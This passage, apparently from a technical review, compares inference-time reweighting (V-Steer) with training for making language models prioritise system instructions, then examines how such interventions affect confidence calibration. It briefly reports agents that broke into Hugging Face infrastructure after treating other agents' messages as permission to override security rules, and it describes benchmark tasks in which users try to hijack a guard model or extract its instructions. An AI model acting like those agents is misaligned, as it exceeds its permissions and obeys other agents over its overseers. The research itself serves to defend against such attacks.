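| Round the weights to 8 and 4 bits | Recall rises clearly above that of the comparison model, rounded in the same way |
| Retrain on some forgotten facts and test on independent ones | Accuracy rises more than in the comparison model |
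| Load the files in standard software, without hooks or separate adapters | The forgotten answers return |

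## Giving system instructions priority by reweighting or by training

The unlearning papers never applied their attention targets at inference, so they can't show how training compares with reweighting. Researchers have come closer to a direct comparison in work on making models follow a system instruction over a user instruction that contradicts it. A system instruction is text that a developer places before the conversation, such as "answer only in English". Developers expect models to respect an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user's messages and both outrank text returned by tools such as web search.

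*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

### Two tests with conflicting instructions

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 everyday tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints. For example, the system message might ask for at least 10 sentences and the user for fewer than 5. Each constraint in a pair was given priority in turn, making 1,200 prompts, and a program checked which constraint the answer satisfied. The six models tested followed a constraint 75 to 91 percent of the time when it was the only one, but when two conflicted, they obeyed the system message in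 only 10 to 46 percent of cases on average.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of conflict, with 3,538 examples in nine tasks. In the rule-following tasks, the system and user messages give incompatible formatting rules. In the task-execution tasks, the system message might ask for the verbs in a text while the user asks for a translation. In the safety tasks, the model acts as a guard that may say "Access Granted" only after receiving the right password, and the user tries to trick it into saying the phrase anyway or revealing its instructions. In the tool-use tasks, the conflicting instruction is in a tool's output. Each task also has an "aligned" version without a conflict and a "reference" version with everything in one message. GPT-4o's score fell from 91.9 percent on the reference version to 70.0 percent under conflict, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 92.3 to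 14.0 percent.

### How V-Steer works

V-Steer, the method of Zeng and colleagues, edits cached values. It needs two spans: the privileged instruction $A$ and the conflicting instruction $B$. The model first processes the prompt as usual. The software keeps the values, the attention weights at the last prompt position, and the most likely first token of the answer, $y$. For each head $h$, it then computes how much each span adds to the logit of $y$. For the privileged span this is

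$$\phi_{h,A} = \sum_{j \in A} r_y \cdot W_O^{(h)}\big(a_{hj}\, v_{hj}\big),$$

where $r_y$ is the vector that converts the model's final state into the logit of $y$. The formula for $B$ is the same.

V-Steer selects the heads in which $\phi_{h,B}$ exceeds $\phi_{h,A}$ by more than a small margin. In those heads it multiplies the values of $A$ by 3.5 and the values of $B$ by 0.25, and the model then generates its answer from the edited cache. Suppose the system instruction is to answer in English, the user's instruction is to answer in French, and the likely first token is "Je". If, in some head, the French instruction adds 1.1 to the logit of "Je" and the English instruction adds 0.4, V-Steer edits that head.

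This attribution counts only the direct path from a head to the output and ignores what later layers do with the head's contribution. That omission seems to matter little, since a gradient-based version that includes the later layers gave nearly the same accuracy. Relying on a single token looks riskier. "Je" is enough to identify the language of an answer, but the first word is little help in predicting whether the answer will have 50 words or 300.

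When query heads share values, the software edits the shared values if any head in the group qualifies, so V-Steer also changes some heads that the attribution did not select.

### What scaling the values avoids

Suppose a selected head gives 30 percent of its attention to the system instruction, 40 percent to the user's conflicting instruction and 30 percent to everything else. Applying V-Steer's factors to the attention weights gives 1.05, 0.10 and 0.30. These sum to 1.45, so renormalising gives 0.72, 0.07 and 0.21. The rest of the prompt, which may include the user's actual question, loses almost a third of its weight. Scaling the values instead leaves the coefficients at 1.05, 0.10 and 0.30, so the rest of the prompt contributes the same amount as before.

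The size of this advantage depends on the head. If the two spans hold attention mass $p_A$ and $p_B$, the softmax would divide every weight by

$$1 + 2.5\,p_A - 0.75\,p_B .$$

This equals 1 when the user's instruction gets three and a third times as much attention as the system's. In such a head, the boost and the suppression cancel, and editing the values gives the same output as editing the weights. The advantage is largest in heads that already attend strongly to the system instruction.

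Competition between tokens can also return later. In the example, the coefficients add up to 1.45, so the head may write a longer vector to the residual stream. Llama and Qwen models normalise the stream before each layer reads it, so a longer contribution from one head leaves a smaller share for the others.

### Where the spans come from

V-Steer depends on someone marking the two instructions correctly. For Control Illusion, the software searches for the exact wording of each constraint. For IHEval, it reads the position of the conflicting instruction from the benchmark's metadata and applies different rules to different categories. In the task execution category, the boosted span includes the whole final user message, even the instruction the model should ignore, so the scores there can't come from suppressing that instruction.

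A deployed system has no such metadata, but it can identify the sender of each message. Zeng and colleagues therefore test V-Simple, which boosts the entire system message and suppresses everything the user or a tool supplied. They also had a second language model extract the two constraints. When its prompt included one worked example, this method did nearly as well on Control Illusion as using the exact spans. A third option finds the spans by clustering heads according to where they attend, but on Llama-3.1-8B it reached only 34.2 percent on the basic Control Illusion prompts, compared with 82.9 percent for V-Simple.

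V-Steer also doesn't determine whose instruction should have priority. In another test, both constraints were in the user's message, one attributed to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the executive's constraint 42.1 percent of the time. When Zeng and colleagues boosted the intern's constraint, that rate fell to 14.9 percent.

### Training a model to respect the order

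OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) introduced training on conflicting instructions to give system instructions priority. The trained models were much more robust than a model given only a system message listing the priorities, though in some cases combining the training with the message worked best. Later methods differ mainly in how they produce the training signal.

RealGuardrails combines 1,850 real system prompts with 18,497 user requests, some of which conflict with the prompts. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate good answers to these requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to prefer the better answer in each of 9,968 pairs. HieraCRO, from NVIDIA's HieraSuite, also optimises on preferences. It uses a large collection of system and user instructions and repeats the optimisation several times, guided by written principles for each context.

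In *Beyond Oracle*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for reference answers by pairing each artificial conflict with a small program that checks whether an answer obeys the right instruction. They first use supervised training on answers that pass, then reinforcement learning with the program's verdict as the reward. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2026 with IH-Challenge and reports that models trained on its tasks were also better at resisting malicious instructions in tool outputs.

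*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models that reason before they answer, using checkable rewards, and its results show how much prompting can contribute. On IHEval's conflicting tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 4.4 percent without reasoning and 26.6 percent with it. A hint that stated the priorities raised the score to 33.3 percent, and training raised it to 38.7 percent. Training accounts for about 5 of the 34 points gained, although the training data contained no tool messages.

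Chen and colleagues created conflicts from pairs of text-processing commands. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Running both commands as code automatically produces the right and wrong answers. They trained two models with DPO on 9,544 such pairs and measured conflict resistance, which is performance under conflict divided by performance without it. Averaged over four other benchmarks, conflict resistance rose by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points in Gemma4-12B-it. The training pairs look nothing like ordinary requests, so this is good evidence that the models learned something general about roles.

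Geng and colleagues had less success with adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained on four types of conflict, tested on the other two, and found inconsistent gains even though the underlying tasks were the same. They describe their training setup as naive.

### Role embeddings and FocalLoRA

Two methods change how the model represents or attends to roles, instead of only rewarding the right answers. Instructional Segment Embedding adds a learned role vector to each token's own vector:

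$$x_j = e(t_j) + s(r_j),$$

where $t_j$ is the token and $r_j$ says whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message or other data. The role vector can serve as the mark that fixed parameters need if they are to boost one span and not another. Users can't change $r_j$, because the software assigns it, but the serving software has to pass role labels to the model.

*Don't Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents FocalLoRA, the trained method most similar to attention reweighting. FocalLoRA compares each head's attention on normal and conflicting prompts, using several measures of divergence, and picks the heads whose attention changes most. It then trains adapters on only the queries and keys of those heads, with a loss that moves attention towards the system tokens. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the paper reports a 35.52 percent improvement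 in obeying system instructions after training about 1.5 million parameters, or 0.0188 percent of the total.

FocalLoRA selects heads whose attention reacts to a conflict, while V-Steer selects heads through which the lower-priority text influences the answer more. A head can react strongly and still have little effect on the output, for the same reason that a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large contribution.

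*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) uses conflict-sensitive heads less directly. It trains adapters only in layers that contain a sizeable share of these heads, for example 5 percent. During preference training, it gives more weight to tokens when these heads account for more of their attribution.

Zeng and colleagues describe role embeddings and FocalLoRA but include neither in their result tables. The shared tests cover RealGuardrails, verifier-based training and HieraCRO.

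### Results on Control Illusion

The table shows the percentage of answers that obeyed the prioritised constraint on the short prompts. The fourth row comes from Geng and colleagues, who numbered the constraints and stated in the user's message which one takes priority.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, no conflict | 80.3 | 86.4 | 89.9 |
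| Conflict, no help | 6.8 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| System message adds "You must always follow this constraint" | 10.8 | 11.8 | 31.7 |
| Numbered constraints and a stated priority | 52.4 | 53.7 | 79.7 |
| V-Steer, exact spans | 83.5 | 74.2 | 83.2 |
| V-Simple, whole messages | 82.9 | 69.4 | 85.4 |

V-Steer restores most of the obedience to system instructions that models lose when a user's instructions conflict with them. Zeng and colleagues compare it only with the weak prompt in the third row. Compared with a prompt that numbers the constraints, V-Steer with exact spans gains 3.5 points on the 70-billion-parameter model, down from about 52, though its gain remains large on the smaller models. Geng and colleagues point out that numbering is often impractical because someone has to find and label the user's constraint first, but V-Steer with exact spans needs the same information.

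Attention steering reached 58 to 79 percent, below V-Steer in every setting. Zeng and colleagues tuned both methods with the same procedure and budget, and they tested attention steering on the selected heads and on all heads.

### Results on IHEval

The comparison by category includes several trained methods but leaves out tool use. "Prompt" means a standard text that tells the model to follow the hierarchy.

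| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: rules | tasks | safety | Qwen2.5-7B: rules | tasks | safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| RealGuardrails, supervised | 25.2 | 31.4 | 77.1 | 24.9 | 33.7 | 61.2 |
| RealGuardrails, supervised and DPO | 64.9 | 51.2 | 85.5 | 53.3 | 46.2 | 20.7 |
| Verifier-based training | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 47.6 | 37.6 |
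| Prompt | 17.0 | 10.9 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| V-Steer | 70.8 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 | 30.4 |
| V-Steer and prompt | 67.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| V-Simple | 71.3 | 10.0 | 61.5 | 52.2 | 15.4 | 31.9 |
| V-Simple and prompt | 67.6 | 31.8 | 75.4 | 47.5 | 25.5 | 35.6 |

V-Steer beats every trained method at following rules, narrowly on Qwen and by 6 points on Llama. Training does better on safety in both models. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is partly because resisting an attempt to extract the system message requires withholding information, not obeying a constraint. Boosting the system message may even make this harder, because the message contains the password. On Llama, V-Steer raised success at resisting hijacking from 19.2 to 58.7 percent, but at resisting extraction only from 11.3 to 19.4 percent.

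V-Simple has a higher safety score on Llama but barely improves task execution, which requires the text in the user's message. Suppressing that message blocks attacks but also hides the material the model should work on.

No version of V-Steer is best in all categories, so a host has to choose one. If the three categories count equally, the best trained method averages 67.2 on Llama, compared with 59.9 for the best version of V-Steer. On Qwen, the averages are 46.2 and 43.6. Training doesn't help in every category either. On Qwen, the DPO stage of RealGuardrails more than doubled the rules score but cut the safety score from 61.2 to 20.7.

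HieraCRO appears only in a second comparison, which uses overall scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 29.1 | 19.8 | 11.4 |
| HieraCRO | 65.2 | 52.5 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| V-Steer | 63.8 | 53.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| V-Steer and prompt | 65.6 | 54.2 | 33.0 | 47.6 |
| V-Simple | 46.6 | 41.0 | 24.1 | 33.8 |
| V-Simple and prompt | 47.7 | 39.9 | 27.2 | 45.7 |

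V-Steer with the prompt beats HieraCRO on three of the four models, but only by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On Llama, the lead depends on one of the nine tasks, classification, where adding the prompt raised the score from 34.1 to 99.2 percent and the overall average by 7 points. On the two tool-use tasks, V-Steer with the prompt scored 0.1 and 11.0 percent. Llama also does badly on these tasks when no instructions conflict, so the scores are weak evidence about V-Steer, but they don't support using it to protect an agent from instructions hidden in web pages.

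### What V-Steer costs

Zeng and colleagues used V-Simple to measure the effect on general abilities, because ordinary questions contain no conflicting spans to mark. At the default factors, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU fell 8.5 points, from 66.1 to 57.6 percent. Its score fell 2.3 points on IFEval and 1.9 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some loss is unsurprising, since V-Simple weakens the message that contains the question.

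A milder setting multiplies the user's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25. This shrinks the MMLU loss to 1.9 points, but obedience on Control Illusion falls from 82.9 to 60.6 percent. Leaving the user's values unchanged gives the same MMLU score but only 42.5 percent obedience, so the milder suppression added 18 points of obedience without lowering the MMLU score further.

When the two messages agree, an ideal method would change nothing. V-Steer lowered Llama's average on the aligned version of IHEval from 55.6 to 53.6 percent. Scores on most tasks changed by about 3 points or less, but those on the two safety tasks fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. In these tasks the user enters a password, so a model guarding access in practice would mishandle more legitimate attempts.

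Steering every head instead of only the selected ones raised obedience by at most 1.4 points. It also raised the rate of collapse, where an answer repeats the same five-word sequence more than twice, from 0.02 to 0.29 percent. If those rates cover all four sets of 1,200 prompts in the comparison, that is an increase from about 1 answer to about 14. The result favours selecting heads, but collapse was rare either way.

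As the factors became very strong, the score for resisting hijacking kept rising, partly because the text became too garbled to contain the words the attacker wanted. If safety were the only measure, this garbling would look like an improvement.

V-Steer hardly affects speed once the answer begins. On Llama-3.1-8B, each token took 10.3 milliseconds without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with a form of attention steering that can't use a fast attention routine. V-Steer does need an attribution step for each prompt, while a trained model that keeps its original structure needs no extra step.

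### Whether the trained methods faced equal checks

The two approaches were not compared under the same conditions, and some differences favour steering while others favour training. On IHEval, V-Steer is given the location of the conflicting instruction, while a trained model has to detect the conflict itself. V-Simple is a fairer comparison because it uses only the roles, which a trained model also receives. HieraCRO beats the better version of V-Simple on all four models, by 0.8 points on Llama and by 11.5 to 17.5 points on the Qwen models. The claim that V-Steer matches training therefore holds when something else has already located the conflict.

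Zeng and colleagues report less about the side effects of the trained methods than about those of V-Steer. They give no MMLU score, aligned score or collapse rate for RealGuardrails, verifier-based training or HieraCRO, so we can't tell from their results whether training or reweighting does more damage. The evidence for V-Steer also comes from different versions of the method. The general-ability tests used V-Simple, the aligned test used exact spans without the prompt, and the best overall scores came from exact spans with the prompt.

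Chen and colleagues tested their trained models on eight benchmarks without conflicts, including MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. The mean score rose by 1.7 points in Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 1.1 in Gemma4-12B-it. This suggests that training can give priority to system instructions with little loss of general performance, but the models and most of the tests differ from Zeng and colleagues', so the figures don't show that training reduces general performance less than V-Steer does. In a small share of cases, the trained models did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and conclude that training also needs examples without conflicts.

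Chen and colleagues also used a broader evaluation than V-Steer's. It included *IH-Benchmark* (2026), whose strictest system prompts require the model to keep the original rule and give a scripted refusal, and a benchmark from *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which has 78,894 test cases in six languages. But they did not test attacks designed specifically against their trained models, and V-Steer's scores also come from fixed prompts. If a host relied on a second model to find the conflicting text, an attacker could try to word the request so that this model fails to detect it.

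A fair comparison of reweighting and training would give both methods only the role labels, run them on the same models, and apply the conflict, aligned and general-ability tests to each. Zeng and colleagues propose an intermediate method that would freeze the model and train only the factors by which each layer and head scales its cached values. Training would set the strength of the edit, but the software would still have to specify which tokens to scale.

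## Measuring the effect on confidence

Both reweighting and training can change a model's confidence in its answers. Accuracy and obedience scores don't measure this change, because they only measure how often the model gives the wanted answer.

### Token probability, stated confidence and outside scores

Researchers measure confidence in three ways. Token probability is the probability the model gives to its own answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "85" or "yes". An outside uncertainty score comes from a separate calculation, such as SAR or a probe (a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether its answer is right).

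An intervention can change a model's stated confidence without changing its ability to answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar looked for directions in the model's internal states that correspond to calibration and to stated confidence, and found that they were nearly at right angles. Adding multiples of the stated-confidence direction raised or lowered the confidence the model reported, roughly in proportion. The model was only reporting its confidence at that point, not solving the problem, so its ability to answer was unaffected.

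### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\big| ,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Zero is the best value.

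The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) point out in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and ECE is not. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability on each question. A model that is right 60 percent of the time can get an ECE of zero by reporting 0.60 for every answer, which doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. Its Brier score would be 0.24, whereas a model that reported 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would score zero on both measures. Papers also define the scores differently. Miao and colleagues use 25 bins for ECE and add up the squared errors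 over all the answer options for the Brier score, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the formulas above.

ECE and AUROC, which measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, can also rank models differently. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), report an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.73 for a Gemma model, and an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The two models used different confidence scales, so this comparison is only an illustration.

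Suppose a model reports the same confidence for every answer, and a developer then boosts its attention to a span of the prompt.

| Invented example | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.2800 | 0.2725 |

Accuracy has risen and calibration has worsened, yet the Brier score has improved slightly. When every answer has the same confidence $c$ and the accuracy is $a$, the Brier score equals $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first term, which measures miscalibration, rose from 0.0400 to 0.0625, but the second, which depends only on accuracy, fell from 0.24 to 0.21. Reporting only accuracy and the Brier score would therefore hide the worse calibration.

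The damage matters if other software relies on the confidence. A system that acts only on answers with confidence above 0.90 would have acted on none of these answers before the change but would act on all of them afterwards, and 30 percent would be wrong. Any correction fitted before the change, such as reading 0.80 as 0.60, would also no longer apply, so the developer has to refit it after changing the boost.

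### Why a boosted span can make a model more certain

Suppose a prompt contains the false sentence "The capital of France is Lyon", and the output of one attention head determines the logits for Lyon and Paris. Per unit of attention, the sentence adds 5 to the logit of Lyon, and the rest of the prompt adds 4 to the logit of Paris. If each gets half of the attention, the logits are 2.5 and 2.0, and the probability of Lyon is 0.62. A threefold boost raises the sentence's share to 75 percent, which changes the logits to 3.75 and 1.0 and raises the probability of Lyon to 0.94. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so boosting a false sentence can increase certainty as much as boosting a true one.

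A boost can also reduce certainty. If the sentence starts with 20 percent of the attention, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.90. The same boost raises the sentence's share to 43 percent, and the probability of Paris falls to 0.54. Certainty should therefore fall as the boosted span's influence approaches that of the model's memory, and rise once the span has more influence.

This is an inference from the attention equations, not an experimental result. The CounterFact tests of SEKA are consistent with it. When SEKA edited the keys of a fact that contradicted the model's training, the model preferred that fact in about 99 percent of cases. But that score shows only which of two answers is more probable, not by how much. A direct test would boost attention to true and false versions of the same sentences and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) for each. PASTA, SpotLight and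 InstABoost are usually compared on success rate, accuracy and fluency, which don't measure calibration.

Unwarranted certainty does the most harm when a model is allowed to decline questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used activation steering to change the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. From the strongest steering towards low confidence to the strongest towards high confidence, the share of questions the model declined fell from 66.5 to 7.0 percent. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent, but because it answered many more, the share of all questions it answered wrongly rose from about 14 to 43 percent.

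### Three interventions that reduce overconfidence

Three studies from 2026 try to correct overconfidence by changing parts of the model while it runs: *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, April), *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June), and *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, October).

| Study | What it changes | When it acts | Confidence measured |
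|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Outputs of ten components, mostly feed-forward blocks | On every answer, while the model states its confidence | A stated number from 0 to 99 |
| Li and colleagues | Outputs of attention heads in four layers, scaled by learned factors | After the answer, if a probe suspects an error | A stated "yes" or "no" |
| Ren and colleagues | Outputs of six to eight attention heads, set to zero | On every question, while the model answers | Token probability of the chosen option |

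None of these methods boosts attention to a span, and scaling a head's output doesn't change how that head divides its attention among tokens. The three results therefore show that changing a model's internals can improve calibration, but not how PASTA or SpotLight would affect it.

### The circuit behind inflated stated confidence

Zhao and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered, then rated its confidence. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They kept the cases in which this preference dropped sharply and used gradients to trace which components caused the difference.

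Most of the signal came from a small part of each network. Keeping only 3,000 of more than half a million connections between components preserved at least 70 percent of it, and removing those 3,000 eliminated 74 to 79 percent. In Qwen, the ten most important components were almost all feed-forward blocks in later layers. In Llama, they included two attention heads.

In a control experiment on Qwen, confidence fell by about the same amount when the researchers inserted the true answer (8.5 on their scale), a plausible wrong answer (7.7) or an unrelated phrase (8.7). The circuit therefore responds to whether an answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is true.

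To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues applied activation steering to the ten components, subtracting a fixed vector from each one's output at the position just before the model states its confidence. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of Platt scaling, which does not change the model but fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | Best steering | Platt scaling |
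|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Steering improves calibration a great deal, but Platt scaling does better in every row. Platt scaling needs questions with known answers, but so did finding the circuit and the best steering strength. The researchers present their method as evidence about the mechanism and don't claim that it beats other calibration methods.

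The ECE figures also do not reflect a loss in the quality of the confidence scores. On PopQA, raising the steering strength in Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were already fixed, so accuracy could not have changed. The stronger setting must have brought average confidence closer to average accuracy while making the individual scores less informative about which answers were right. This is plausible because the circuit used to lower confidence barely responds to correctness.

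### Scaling heads when a probe suspects an error

Li and colleagues try to avoid this loss with probe-conditioned head intervention (PCHI), which acts only on suspicious answers. The model solves a mathematics problem and fills in fields for its reasoning, its answer and whether it is confident. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" in the confidence field in 97.5 percent of cases, so its stated confidence was almost useless.

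After the answer, while the model processes the fixed text that leads up to "yes" or "no", a probe reads the internal state at layer 18. It estimates the probability $s$ that a confident answer is wrong. If $s$ is at least 0.5, the software multiplies the output of each head in layers 19 to 22 by

$$1 + (g_h - 1)\,s ,$$

where $g_h$ is a factor learned for that head. With $g_h = 0.2$ and $s = 0.75$, the head keeps 40 percent of its output. Below the threshold nothing changes. The edited layers all come after the probe's layer because editing earlier ones would alter the states that the probe learned to read. Anyone who combines a probe with a boost in all layers faces the same problem, and would have to retrain the probe or at least test it again.

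| Model and place of intervention | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) | Wrong "yes" changed to "no" (%) | Right "yes" changed to "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 21.9 | 66.5 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last token before "yes" or "no" | 11.7 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, the five tokens before that | 9.2 | 91.1 | 63.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma3-4B, none | 26.3 | 76.8 | | |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before "yes" or "no" | 16.9 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 11.6 |
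| Gemma3-4B, the five tokens before that | 23.6 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

Unlike the strongest steering of the confidence circuit, PCHI improved calibration and made confidence more informative. Suppose 75 of 100 "yes" answers are right. At Qwen's rates when PCHI acts on the last token, about 21 of the 25 wrong answers and 8 of the 75 right ones would change to "no". Of the remaining "yes" answers, 94 percent would be right. Acting on the five earlier tokens would change fewer right answers and gives a lower ECE, but only 89 percent of the remaining "yes" answers would be right.

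The probe supplies the information about which answers are wrong, and the heads carry it into the stated confidence. The comparison tables omit the simplest alternative, reporting the probe's own score without changing the heads. They do include ordinary activation steering at the same layer, which had almost no effect at the last token.

One control in this study does change attention. Li and colleagues masked part of the text after the probe's layer, so that the tokens leading up to "yes" or "no" could attend to the original problem but not to the model's reasoning or answer. The mask alone raised Qwen's ECE from 21.9 to 22.6 percent and lowered its AUROC from 66.5 to 62.0. Combined with head scaling at the second token, it raised the correction rate for wrong "yes" answers from 0.2 to 80.6 percent. They suggest that without the mask, later tokens dilute the correction by attending to the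 full text again. This is the closest available measurement of how changed attention affects calibration, but it covers only the point where the model reports its confidence. Boosting attention to a span while the model works out its answer could have a different effect.

### Switching off heads for every question

CoCHI, the method of Ren and colleagues, measures a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question as the token probability of its most likely option. The researchers divide fewer than 50 examples into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the confidence is at least 0.5. For each group, they learn a gate between 0 and 1 for every attention head, once with a penalty that favours closing the gates and once with a penalty that favours keeping them open. A head whose gate stays open both times counts as supporting the group's answers.

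CoCHI collects the heads that support confident wrong answers and the heads that don't support confident right ones. It then sets the outputs of the six to eight highest-ranking heads to zero for every question, so questions don't need to be sorted into groups at inference. Like any fixed scaling of heads, this change can be folded into the weights.

On MMLU, CoCHI gave Llama-3.1-8B an ECE of 0.049 and an accuracy of 61.2 percent. Temperature scaling, which divides the output logits by one fitted number, gave 0.057 and 60.1 percent. The 0.008 difference in ECE is about as large as the reported variation in CoCHI's score, 0.009. CoCHI's advantage was larger on medical questions from MedMCQA, where its ECE was 0.037, against 0.056 for temperature scaling. The main results don't include the unmodified model, so they don't show how much CoCHI improves on it.

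Ren and colleagues compare CoCHI with the untouched model on two of the four groups. They report a lower ECE for right answers with low confidence and, by a smaller margin, for wrong answers with high confidence. Accuracy is zero in a group of wrong answers, so the ECE is the average confidence. The lower ECE there means that confidence in those wrong answers fell somewhat, which is useful, but this result doesn't measure calibration over all answers.

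A model can have a low ECE and still answer poorly, so ECE should be read alongside accuracy. In their test of other ways to choose heads, one reached an ECE of 0.069, close to CoCHI's, but accuracy fell sharply to 42.7 percent. The ECE was low because the model's confidence had fallen along with its accuracy.

### Calibration on retained questions after training

There seems to be no published measurement of expected calibration error (ECE) on retained questions after unlearning. The scores for Attention Shifting and Attention Smoothing Unlearning on retained material cover accuracy, wording and the probability of known answers, none of which measures calibration. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses ECE to check the probabilities from which it judges what a model knows. Applying a temperature to those probabilities lowered the ECE of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.144 to 0.062, but this doesn't show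 how unlearning affects calibration.

The choice of retain loss probably affects confidence. A KL loss should roughly preserve the original confidence on retained examples, whether or not it was well calibrated. Ordinary training on retained answers keeps pushing their probability towards 1, which could make the model overconfident on similar questions it hasn't seen.

The best evidence that training can damage confidence without damaging accuracy comes from knowledge editing, which inserts new facts, whereas unlearning removes old ones. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it on 174 facts that the edits had not targeted. For each fact, the model had to choose between the answer it remembered and the answer in a supplied passage. Anand measured confidence as the absolute difference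 between the two answers' log-probabilities.

Anand sorts these decisions by confidence, computes the error rate for the most confident 10 percent, 20 percent and so on, and takes the area under the resulting curve (AURC). A lower AURC is better. It depends only on the order of the decisions, so rescaling every confidence score by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Perplexity, in the next table, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

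| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Increase in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise, as large as the adapter's changes | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Adapter with cautious settings | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, which edits feed-forward layers | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Strong random noise | 37.25 | 25.97 | 0.088 |

MEMIT is a more convincing example than the adapter, because it did about the same harm to confidence with little damage to MMLU or perplexity. Anand treats the adapter as the clearest case because its MMLU score didn't change, but its perplexity tripled, and random noise that caused a similar rise in perplexity raised AURC by almost as much. Temperature scaling could not repair the harm from these edits, because they had changed which decisions the model was most confident about.

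The size of the effect is uncertain. In a Mistral model, the increase in AURC ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits. The experiment also covered only inserted facts and one kind of decision, so it gives reason to test unlearned models for the same problem but doesn't show that they have it.

### Doubt and invention after forgetting

A developer may want confidence to fall on forgotten questions. The probability of the forgotten answer isn't enough to measure this, because it doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. In another invented example, two unlearned models each give the true birthplace a probability of 0.05. The first gives no city more than 0.07, while the second gives London 0.90. A test based only on the forgotten answer would score them equally, even though the first has low confidence in every city and the second has high confidence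 in a wrong one. If every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so it would be about 0.07 for the first model and 0.90 for the second.

The probability of an answer that a model is meant to forget depends on how the answer is worded. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that had to forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the recorded answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English.

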